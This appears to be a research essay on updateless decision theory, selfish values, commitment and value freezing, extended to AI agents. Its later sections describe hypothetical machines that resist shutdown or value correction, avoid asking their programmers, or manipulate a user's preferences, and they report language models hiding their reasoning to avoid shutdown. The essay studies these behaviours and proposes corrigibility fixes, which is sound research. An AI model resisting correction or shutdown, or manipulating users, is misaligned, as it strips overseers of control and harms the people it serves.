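Other contributors to LessWrong tried to derive a selfish agent's choices from the experiences it expects to have, without first deciding how it values each world. One proposed extending timeless decision theory, a close relative of UDT and functional decision theory. The proposal separates how much you exist, which doesn't shrink when somebody makes more copies of you, from how likely you are to be each of the people you might be. You then follow the strategy that is best for whoever you think you are.

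The contributor found that this breaks down when your decision affects how many copies there are. You need the probability of being each person in order to choose, but those probabilities don't exist until you have chosen. A fixed utility function over worlds avoids this circularity because it assigns a value to each outcome before you ask which person you are. But to do that, it has to include the numbers that the proposal was meant to avoid.

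A test with candy bars revealed a different difficulty. An agent that averaged utilities within each world chose as a selfish maximiser would in one bet, but undervalued the candy bar in another. An agent that added up utilities chose correctly in the second bet but overvalued the bar in the first. The contributor who devised the test concluded that no preferences in Armstrong's theory would maximise one's own expected candy bars in both bets. In a related discussion, a reader couldn't see how identical agents could have different utility functions. The reply was, in effect, that they share one utility function over centred worlds, a kind that UDT doesn't accept.

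An agent that wants to freeze its selfish values therefore has to do more than write down what it wants now. Jack may know all his present preferences and still be unable to tell whether s should be 0 or 1, because no choice he has ever made depended on it. Two people who have behaved alike all their lives could write down different numbers, and then one would pay 60 cents for the ticket and the other would refuse. This is why Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept. He expects agents that can change their definition of it to want to do so.

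Jack can't get the missing number by rewinding to the values he had at the start of his life either. He didn't exist before then, so he has no earlier experience of caring or not caring about a world without him. He could imagine being someone who doesn't yet know whether he will exist, but he would have to decide what that person wanted.

An agent that lets its preferences keep changing can ignore s for any world it has ruled out. In the ticket problem it hasn't ruled out heads, so it must still name a price. If it is selfish and judges only what its own purchase causes, it will pay up to its probability of tails, which is 1/2 on one theory of anthropic reasoning and 2/3 on the other. These are the same two prices as before, but the choice between them now depends on what the agent believes rather than on what it cares about. We can't always infer those beliefs from what an agent buys. Suppose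 two people both care about everyone's winnings. One thinks tails has a probability of 2/3 and counts only her own ticket, while the other thinks the probability is 1/2 and expects her duplicate to buy whenever she does. Both will pay up to 2/3.

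## Whether an earlier viewpoint binds the present agent

Suppose Jack decides how much he values worlds without him and writes down a complete utility function. A year later he wants something else, and he asks why the old function should still govern what he does. People who discuss such cases often conflate three claims that could support an answer, which the example of Omega's coin helps distinguish. The weakest is that an agent can gain by committing in advance. A stronger one is that an agent that made no commitment should act as if it had. The strongest is that an agent should adopt values from before it had any chance to commit to anything.

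| Situation when Omega asks for $100 | Claim that would justify paying |
|---|---|
| The agent heard of the deal on Monday, bound itself to pay, and saw tails on Tuesday | It gains by committing in advance |
| The agent existed on Monday but first hears of the deal after seeing tails on Tuesday | It should act as if it had committed |
| The coin landed before the agent existed, and it has always known the result | It should adopt a viewpoint from before it could commit |

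Freezing requires the weakest claim, because at 7:30 Paul can compare keeping his concern for both copies with losing it, and he has to obey only himself. Paying Omega after the coin has landed tails, without having bound oneself beforehand, requires a stronger claim. Rewinding to before one's first observation requires the strongest, because an agent that has observed nothing could not have planned. A short rewind might require less. Paul could plan at 7:30, so a copy who returns to what he wanted then can say he is keeping a commitment he should have made.

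One can accept the mildest claim and reject the stronger one, as DiGiovanni does.

### Beliefs that came from a lottery

One argument that an earlier viewpoint binds the present agent is that the agent got its present viewpoint by chance, so that viewpoint has no special authority. The argument is clearest for beliefs, where the economist Robin Hanson worked it out in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). Suppose there were a gene for optimism, and you and your sister each had an independent, even chance of inheriting your mother's optimistic version or your father's pessimistic one. You got the optimistic version and she got the pessimistic one. If that is the only reason you are more hopeful than she is, it is hard to see why you should trust your estimates over hers.

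An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it starts from. In the usual models every agent knows everyone's prior for certain, so nobody can ask how likely they were to get a different one. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage at which agent i has a pre-prior, qᵢ, which covers both ordinary events and which priors the agents will receive. His pre-rationality condition is

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

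Agent i's prior must give an event E the same probability that its pre-prior gives E conditional on nature having assigned the priors p₁ to pₙ. The agent's starting beliefs must therefore be the ones it would have reached by treating its own creation as evidence.

Only the agent's own prior appears on the right, so once the agent knows that prior, it learns nothing more about E from anyone else's. Suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only where one was more likely, and that the other's prior had no such independent connection to the facts. But under Mendel's rules, siblings have the same chance of inheriting the optimistic gene, whether or not optimism is warranted. Hanson concludes that people who agree about this must have the same prior. In a later blog post,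 *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he compares inheriting a prior by chance to having someone stick a probe into your brain and change it at random, which you would probably want to reverse. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly asks how you can favour your own prior when it might have been switched with someone else's at birth.

Dai applied the condition to an AI that will see one toss of a coin, A. Its programmer tosses another coin, B, and gives the AI a prior of 0.6 for heads on A if B lands one way and 0.4 if it lands the other. To meet the condition, the AI must believe that heads on A is more likely when it gets the higher prior, but the programmer says the coins are unconnected. Hanson suggested that an agent in this position should change its prior to whatever the condition prescribes. Dai pointed out that an AI that got 0.6 would then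 keep 0.6, because its beliefs about the case that occurred already meet the condition. Its beliefs fail the condition only for the case in which it would have got 0.4.

Dai wondered whether the AI could instead reach an agreement with the AI it might have been. The two are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would too. Only 0.5 is symmetric between them. To check whether the move is worthwhile, we can score each AI by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the result, as with the urn, and let the AI that got 0.6 judge every case by its own belief.

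| Cases the AI counts | Average score if each keeps its prior | Average score if both move to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the case in which it got 0.6 | −0.673 | −0.693 |
| Both cases equally | −0.714 | −0.693 |

Higher scores are better, so the AI gains by moving only if it still gives weight to the case in which B landed the other way. If it has stopped caring about that case, moving leaves it slightly worse off. At least in this example, then, the bargain appeals only to an agent that already cares about a possibility it knows didn't happen.

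An agent may also have reason to think its own starting point was the better one. One of Dai's readers imagined a lottery for an AI construction kit. The winner builds an AI that gives any lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If a superstitious woman had won instead, she would have built an AI that gave her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. The first AI can surely regard the second as mistaken without moving its own estimate toward the second's. Hanson agreed that the first AI doesn't meet his condition, and said his main aim was to rule out lasting disagreement among people who all believe that none of them is crazy. Even they might not end up with the same prior, because, as *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out, they would first have to agree about whom they could have been. If Alice includes all humans and Bob includes only those who can follow this kind of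 reasoning, they will still reach different priors.

### Values that came from a lottery

Genes and upbringing affect what people want as well as what they believe. Dai asked whether we should therefore also treat our utility functions as something a hypothetical earlier agent learned about. Let W be that agent's values, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be the utility functions you might have received. The parallel condition is that W, after the agent learns you received uᵢ, should equal uᵢ. Dai added that learning a fact doesn't change what one values, so W is the same whichever function you received. The condition therefore requires W to equal every uᵢ, which is possible only if all the uᵢ are identical.

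Dai thought this might count against pre-rationality, because it would require everyone you might have been to share your values. A supporter of rewinding could welcome that requirement, since it seems to rule out Ann wanting her own welfare more than Ben's. But the requirement follows only if learning a fact doesn't change one's values, and for a narrowing agent it does. If W gives weight to everyone's welfare until the agent learns that it is Ann, and then only to Ann's, the selfish Ann meets the condition, and so does the selfish Ben. Ann could also accept Dai's premise and say that she and Ben already share a utility function over centred worlds. The condition therefore can't show that Ann should return to caring about everyone unless we assume that learning who she was shouldn't have changed her values.

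Hanson was willing to consider a similar condition for preferences, but he didn't see why it would make everyone's preferences the same. A belief about a coin shouldn't vary with something unrelated to the coin. But values, he thought, are about the person who has them, so they can reasonably change when the person changes and the world doesn't. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski similarly finds it reasonable for two people who differ only through genetic chance to average their beliefs but not their values, though he admits that the distinction between beliefs and values is somewhat fuzzy.

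Paul's case falls within the fuzzy part because the 1/2 he gave each copy at 7:30 could be a probability or a degree of concern. Hearing the bell gave him a good reason to change a probability, and Hanson's distinction lets a degree of concern change. Under either reading, the copy's origins give him no reason to go back.

Demski also asks why an agent that never had a pre-prior would accept a rule stated in terms of one. He can imagine building a robot that repairs its beliefs when it finds that a cosmic ray has altered them. But that robot has an earlier state and is designed to restore it. A person who asks what she would have valued before she had any values has no earlier state to restore and no design that makes her restore it.

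In the same exchange, Dai argued that changing your values over time is irrational because it makes your decisions inconsistent. Hanson replied that conflicts are unfortunate but hardly irrational, whether between two people or two stages of one life. The counterargument was that people who could easily bind their future selves, and didn't mind doing so, would be irrational to let those selves have different preferences. Hanson answered that a slave owner would also want to mould his slaves to share his preferences, and asked whether we should treat our future selves as slaves. The discussion then turned to friends. You might well decline to mould a friend to share your preferences, even if you could do it easily, and nobody would call you irrational. Perhaps the same is true of your future selves. One possible answer was that moulding a friend harms him as judged by his current preferences,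 whereas your future selves don't exist yet.

This answer supports freezing more than rewinding. When Paul freezes his preferences at 7:30, he prevents selfish copies from coming into existence. A copy who considers rewinding at 8:01 is already selfish, and he would have to give up his own preferences. He wrongs nobody if he chooses to, but the earlier Paul's wishes don't oblige him to do it, any more than your wishes oblige your friend to become like you.

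### Loyalty to a past self

Someone might honor an earlier self's commitments without thinking that rationality requires it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes interpreting UDT and functional decision theory this way, under the name "commitment theory". Suppose Omega will reveal an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. Making the threat in itself leaves Omega slightly worse off, so it does so only if it expects you to pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit beforehand to refusing, if you can. The post recommends doing this for all such cases at once, through a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who makes this commitment will act as functional decision theory recommends, but she needn't believe that she is changing the past, or even that she is acting rationally.

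The post applies this to a version of MacAskill's bomb. The agent weeps, reaches for the harmless box and finds she can't take it, because she would be betraying her past self. The post compares the commitment to telling yourself at night to get up early and then doing it, but leaves open whether anyone could keep such a commitment when their life was at stake.

The post calls it a tautology that making the great commitment is good. This is true of bets that are still open, but not of all the other bets the commitment covers. Suppose that on Monday you expect Omega to approach you about two coins on Nesov's terms. One will land on Tuesday. The other landed last week, and you saw tails. Given what you know on Monday, a commitment to pay on both is worth $4,950 − $100 = $4,850, while a commitment to pay only on Tuesday's coin is worth $4,950. Committing to pay on the first coin would have been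 good before it landed last week, but now it costs you $100. Calling the whole commitment good therefore replaces the mildest claim, about what is good to commit to now, with a stronger one about what would have been good to commit to then.

Loyalty may fill that gap for some people. A man can carry out a dead friend's wishes without ever having promised to, and he could do the same for his own past self. This requires that the friend had wishes. Paul had some at 7:30, but a newborn has none about copies or coins, and a hypothetical person behind a veil never had any. Loyalty can therefore support paying in a mugging one has already lost, but it gives little support to adopting values from before one could commit. The post's writer doesn't fully accept the framing either, and thinks nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it sets aside.

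### Resolute choice

Some philosophers make the bolder claim that it can be rational to keep to a plan even when one's present preferences favour dropping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will already be in your account by the afternoon. Most people would gladly drink it for a million dollars, but by then you will have no reason to. Because you can foresee this tonight, you will struggle to form the intention.

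David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves her concerns. In the toxin puzzle, someone who sticks to plans she did well to adopt gets the million, while someone who always picks the best available act does not. They conclude that if she adopted the plan to drink the toxin, she is rationally required to drink it. Many philosophers find this completely counterintuitive and count it as an objection to the theory.

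This reasoning resembles the case for UDT, but it starts from a plan someone made. Suppose the billionaire never told you about his offer and paid you because a brain scan predicted that you would drink the toxin once he explained. That afternoon he explains and hands you the vial. You have no plan to be resolute about, but under UDT you should still drink, as long as the benefit of being someone who drinks outweighs a day's illness. Resolute choice doesn't imply that an agent that made no commitment should act as if it had.

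In Michael Bratman's version, the planner considers how she will see matters at the end of the plan. This helps someone who means to save for retirement but always prefers one more treat first, because she will regret giving in. It helps much less in the toxin and Omega cases, because someone who has kept her health or her money has little to regret. In more recent work, Bratman suggests that a planner whose current preferences conflict with her plan may be under rational pressure to change them rather than act against them. This comes closer to rewinding, though she would still be changing her preferences to fit her own plan.

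The encyclopedia entry is mainly about people who have a large, ongoing concern that their separate choices serve badly. The retirement saver is one of them, because she always wants a decent old age. The copy of Paul who has heard the bell is different, because his concern for the other man didn't last.

### How much to forget

An agent that decides to defer to an earlier viewpoint must still choose which one. Going further back lets it coordinate with more of the people it might have been, because more of them share that viewpoint and can follow a single policy. In the four-person model, going back one step united two people, and going back two steps united all four. After k steps, 2ᵏ people share the viewpoint, but an agent planning from it must also plan for 2ᵏ situations. If the agent has an hour to think and takes them one by one, it has 3.5 seconds for each situation with ten forgotten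 digits, and about three millionths of a second with thirty. A clever planner would look for general rules instead, but it would have to find them without knowing which situations matter most.

Some knowledge is also hard to set aside on its own. Ngo compared a mugging that depends on the millionth digit of pi with one that depends on whether there are infinitely many primes. An agent could forget the digit and lose almost nothing else. But knowing that there are infinitely many primes is closely connected to the ability to do advanced mathematics, so forgetting it could damage the abilities the agent needs to choose a good policy.

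Ngo pictures a commitment as a part of the agent that keeps its vote but no longer learns, and one can measure the harm it does by how often it votes stupidly. He compares this to trauma, a comparison he calls provocative. Someone whom society frightened into conforming as a child may keep obeying long after he has better options. One of Ngo's readers thought it more practical to decide as if one knew only a little less than one does, and to apply the resulting policy only to the medium term. The present agent has to use what it knows now to choose how much knowledge to set aside. It therefore can't say that the earlier viewpoint simply binds it, because it chose that viewpoint over others that would have led it to act differently.

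### Commitment races

When other agents are also deciding what to commit to, each has an incentive to commit too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences can end up in similar races. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves, so each wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. The order that matters depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time.

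Suppose two agents must divide 10 units. An agent that commits early demands 8. An agent that waits accepts 2 if the other committed early, and splits the units evenly if the other also waited. If both demand 8, they fight and get nothing.

| What the agent does | It gets, if the other waits | It gets, if the other commits early |
|---|---|---|
| Commits early | 8 | 0 |
| Waits | 5 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the other agent waits, committing is worth 8p and waiting is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), so committing is better whenever p is above 0.4. When each agent commits with probability 0.6, neither can do better by changing. Each then expects 3.2 units instead of the 5 each would get if both waited, and both get nothing 36 per cent of the time.

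Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once. An agent that goes back as far as possible makes them from the viewpoint with the least information about whom it will meet and what they will consider fair. In his example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then each resolve to punish bullies heavily. They have chosen slightly different standards of fair division, so when they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying and they go to war. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything then.

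Updatelessness doesn't necessarily cure this problem. Some readers think it should, because an agent that has already chosen its policy needn't fear learning about others, but updateless agents with different starting beliefs can still choose policies that clash. Hanson's condition would give them the same beliefs, if they had a reason to adopt it. Another proposal is a compulsory delay before commitments bind, after which each party can withdraw its own in light of what the others decide.

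The race is a stronger objection to returning to early knowledge than to returning to early values. An agent whose values are narrowing can restore its concern for everyone without forgetting what it has learned about the others. If two agents both do this, they want the same outcomes and have much less to fight over. If only one does, the other can take advantage of it, so an agent that restores its concern needs to know whether the other has done the same before deciding how much to give away.

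## What each choice would mean for an artificial agent

Two agents that have stopped caring about each other find it hard to start again, because each has to trust the other to do the same. An AI's builders can prevent this problem because they choose its first utility function and can usually decide when to copy it and when to let it edit its own code.

### A machine that cares about Ann

The builders can specify whose welfare counts without using the word "I". For example, they might write a function that ranks worlds by how well Ann fares. One reader of *Where do selfish values come from?* pointed out that a reflectively consistent agent can easily care about one particular person other than itself.

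Suppose someone duplicates Ann's machine, and one copy can either get Ann 1 unit of welfare on its own or help the other copy get her 2. The original and both copies prefer that Ann get the 2 units, and they still agree after each learns which copy it is. If the machine follows UDT, it also pays Omega whenever Ann would have received the prize. The builders still have to assign a value to worlds with no Ann or with two Anns, as Jack did for worlds without Jack.

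Ann's welfare may depend on what she wants, which the machine's builders know only roughly. They could give the machine their best estimate of her utility function as its goal, or a pointer to the real one. Another reader explained the difference by asking what you would do if you found out your estimate was wrong. A machine with the pointer would correct the estimate, but one whose goal is the estimate itself would carry on as before.

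A machine won't necessarily correct its builders' other mistakes. According to Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, UDT and the successor a causal decision theorist would write both seem reflectively consistent, in different ways. So an AI with either one would see no fault to repair, even if its builders came to regret their choice.

### Forks and continuations

A machine whose goals contain "I" has to work out what counts as "I". *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but concludes that the problem remains unsolved, partly because AIs are easy to copy and can work together in swarms.

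Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, studied how three recent language models treat their copies. Each model played an AI that earns credits by doing tasks, pays 10 credits a round for upkeep, and shuts down for good if its balance falls below zero. It chose between packages of tasks that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. The prompt called the other model either the chooser's "own continuation" or its "fork". The descriptions were otherwise identical, and both said the other model had the same weights and context as the chooser.

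OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did this for a fork. It would also let its continuation shut down in exchange for 100 credits, as if only their combined total mattered. GLM 5.3's behaviour was broadly similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own, and favoured its copies only when the prompt described a repeated evaluation scored on average credits.

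Perrault and Wilder warn that a change of framing can alter these models' behaviour dramatically, so the results may not predict what the models would do in other settings. But if replacing "fork" with "continuation" can change whom a model will give up its existence for, a builder shouldn't rely on the model's own sense of "me" to decide who counts.

### The day the machine can first rewrite itself

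Dai predicted that a selfish machine whose concern narrows with each observation would freeze its values. It would then keep whatever values it had when it first became able to freeze them. That moment might depend on something as incidental as when an engineer lets it edit its code.

Suppose a company duplicates the machine in three rounds, making two copies, then four, then eight. After each round, every copy sees its own room number and stops caring about copies that saw a different number. Later, one of the eight can give up 1 unit so that another, picked at random, gets 2. The recipient has nothing to give in return.

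| When the machine can first fix its values | Size of each group whose members care about one another | Chance that the chooser gives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 8 | 100% |
| Between the first and second rounds | 4 | 3/7, or about 43% |
| Between the second and third rounds | 2 | 1/7, or about 14% |
| After the third round | 1 | 0% |

A machine that fixes its values after one round cares about the four of the final eight copies that will continue its life, but never about the other four. Concern can also become one-sided if one copy is allowed to fix its values just before it sees its room number and its twin is allowed to just after. The first will always be willing to make sacrifices for the second, but the second will never do the same for the first.

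The builders can avoid these accidents by fixing how much each copy counts before they make the first duplicate. They could also restore the lost concern later, but by then each copy would have a reason to resist them.

### What the theorems on self-preservation cover

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that can rewrite itself would choose not to. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance.

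Their agent has one prior and one utility function, u, and its observations include its memories. Some of its actions are self-modifying, meaning they force its policy to give certain responses to certain other observations. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, as when a robot only pretends to take a soldering iron to its own circuits. So every self-modifying policy π has an effective policy, eff(π), that behaves the same way without self-modifying.

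The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version that compares whole policies. It assumes that the world is fair, in the sense that the agent's expected utility depends only on how it behaves:

E(u | π) = E(u | eff(π)).

Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. A realistic agent can't work out all its future choices in advance.

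They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, the original version, which chooses its response to one observation at a time. One theorem shows that UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself if it can never get stuck with a policy that is worse than another but can't be improved by changing any single response. But this condition nearly assumes that the agent makes good decisions.

Another theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the world must react to it exactly as it would to an agent that already responded that way. The agent must know that it will use the same rule for later choices, and must expect the separate choices it makes with that rule to fit together. It must also know how good its best later action will be, but not which action it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move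 will be before you know the move. They describe all these results as "mathematical sketches".

Ann's machine fits this setting, because u can be any fixed ranking of worlds. The narrowing machine doesn't, because it would need a different u after each observation, which the theorems don't cover. Paul's case shows that their conclusion can then fail. At 7:30, he assigns +0.5 to forcing the bell-city copy to accept 1 unit of pain so that the other copy is spared 2. He assigns 0 to leaving the bell-city copy free to refuse, so he strictly prefers the modification.

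Once a narrowing machine has frozen its values, it has a single utility function and the theorems can apply to it. They apply equally whether the machine froze its values when it cared about eight copies or only about itself, so we can't use a proof that an agent will preserve its values to judge whether they were worth preserving.

The single prior is also a problem because a machine with limited computing power may begin with nearly arbitrary beliefs. Demski and colleagues therefore doubt that it should always do what its earliest self would have committed to. They illustrate the alternative with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely. Omega first lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Then, with the sides labeled as in Nesov's version, it asks for $10 on tails and pays $100 on heads.

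If all ten practice tosses land tails, the chance of tails on the next toss is 11/12. If Omega bases the prize on what the agent would do after seeing those ten tosses, paying is worth 100/12 − 110/12, or about −$0.83, and a UDT agent refuses. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, a UDT agent pays however the practice tosses landed. So an updateless agent should ignore evidence only when the predictor does. Demski and colleagues want a machine to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but they don't yet know how to build one that does.

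### A machine that is supposed to learn its values

So far, the builders have known what they want the machine to value. If they instead expect it to learn this from people, a machine that freezes its values early will stop learning too soon. Armstrong (2015) illustrates the conflict in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* with a machine that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The machine considers it equally likely that it should value cakes and that it should value deaths. Before acting, it can ask which is right, and it will then adopt the answer.

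| How the machine judges its later act | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| By its present, evenly divided values | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| By the values it will have then, if either answer is equally likely | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have then, if it knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the top row, the machine avoids asking its programmers because it might learn to value cakes and make only one. It would also have an incentive to freeze its values. Once it had done so, asking would no longer put those values at risk, but it wouldn't help the programmers, because the machine would cause three deaths whatever they said.

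If the machine judges its later acts by its later values, it is willing to ask when it can't predict the answer. But when it knows the answer will be "cake", it again prefers not to hear it. If cakes were easier to make than deaths, it would seek out that answer.

Armstrong therefore adds a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics. Let C(u) mean that u is the correct utility function, and let a be any action. Then

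E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

The machine's actions can't change the probability it expects to give u in future. If it knows that it would hear "cake", it must already value only cakes, so it gains nothing by avoiding the answer.

A machine that meets this condition can still prefer not to be told which good is right. Suppose it doesn't know which good is easier to make, but expects to hear that the harder one is right. Cakes and deaths each keep a 1/2 probability of being right, so the condition is met. But once told, the machine will make one of the harder good instead of three of the easier one, which lowers its expected utility from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact as well, such as that deaths are easier to make.

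Even this wouldn't make a selfish agent content to let its values change. At 7:30 Paul gives the bell-city copy a weight of 1/2, and he expects that weight to become 1 or 0 with equal chances, so the expected weight is still 1/2. He still wants to prevent the change because both copies of him will exist and each could refuse to help the other, whereas Armstrong's machine will end up with one set of values.

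Armstrong didn't know how to build a machine that meets the full condition, so he also proposed a simpler one that is indifferent to having its values changed. It maximises u until it gets a signal to maximise v instead. The signal passes through a device that has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. If it gets through, the machine's utility becomes

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the signal is blocked).

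Suppose the machine expects 10 units of u if it never switches and 4 units of v if it does. After switching, its utility is v − 4 + 10, which also averages 10, so it gains nothing by blocking or hastening the signal to switch. It works only for u before the switch and only for v afterwards.

This machine lets its values keep changing and doesn't want to freeze or rewind them. That is useful only if the builders control which signals can change its values. If seeing its room number were one of these signals, it would stop caring about its copies without resisting the change. Armstrong also admits that the machine would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. It may also neglect the mechanism that updates its values, or build helpers that lack such a mechanism.

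Hudson (2025) works on the same problem in *Corrigibility Transformation*. He calls a goal corrigible if it gives an agent no reason to avoid changes that its developers request through approved channels. In one example, a robot's direct route to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. The robot can refuse the request, or it can first detour to press a button that prevents such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the tile triggers a request half the time, and the detour takes 1 away from that value.

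| What the robot does | Value under the original goal | Reward under Hudson's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes directly and refuses shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Goes directly and accepts shutdown | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Presses the button and refuses shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button and accepts shutdown | 9 | 9 + δ |

Hudson gives the robot the reward it would have expected from refusing, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. The robot also considers only the reward for its current step, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later. It goes directly to the target and accepts any request to shut down.

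Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal, as long as preserving the goal isn't itself part of the goal. An extension of the method makes any agents the machine creates corrigible too, which addresses one of Armstrong's worries. When Hudson tested the method in simple grid worlds, it worked. He has tried it with language models only through prompts, which sharply reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down.

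### Whether rewinding would undo the training

A machine that rewound all its values to their starting point would lose whatever its designers had taught it. A neural network starts with random weights, so at that point it would have no concern for anyone. The designers would therefore have to choose a later point to rewind to, or rewind only how much each person and copy counts.

Choosing which point in time to take values from is difficult even when the machine's only goal is to serve a person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI that can make Bob believe in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. At first Bob never wants to see them, but if he became a believer, he would always want to.

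If the AI judges everything by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when it met him, it shows them to him forever and keeps him from changing his mind. If it judges each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, it converts him, because he objects only once and then approves every time. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and found that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. They also note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, so a formula alone may not be enough to separate good learning from bad.

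Rewinding only the care weights would preserve more of the training, because a lesson such as not causing deaths doesn't favour one copy over another. But designers sometimes want copies to learn different loyalties. Suppose a company assigns one copy of an assistant to Ann and another to Ben. If Ann's assistant rewinds to before the assignment, it cares equally about both users, so it will choose 2 units for Ben over 1 for Ann, which Ann may not want. To prevent this, the company would have to write each assignment into a fixed utility function. The assistants would then want different things, and their goals could conflict.

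The company might also be wrong about what it wants its assistants to value. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, argues that we are still very far from knowing what values and decision theory should be, and that preserving "normative option value" is the most important thing now. He also opposes building UDT permanently into AIs. This is a strong reason not to freeze all of a machine's values early. But the builders of the eight copies needed to fix only the copies' concern for one another before the first duplication. They could have left open what it means for a copy, or a person, to do well.
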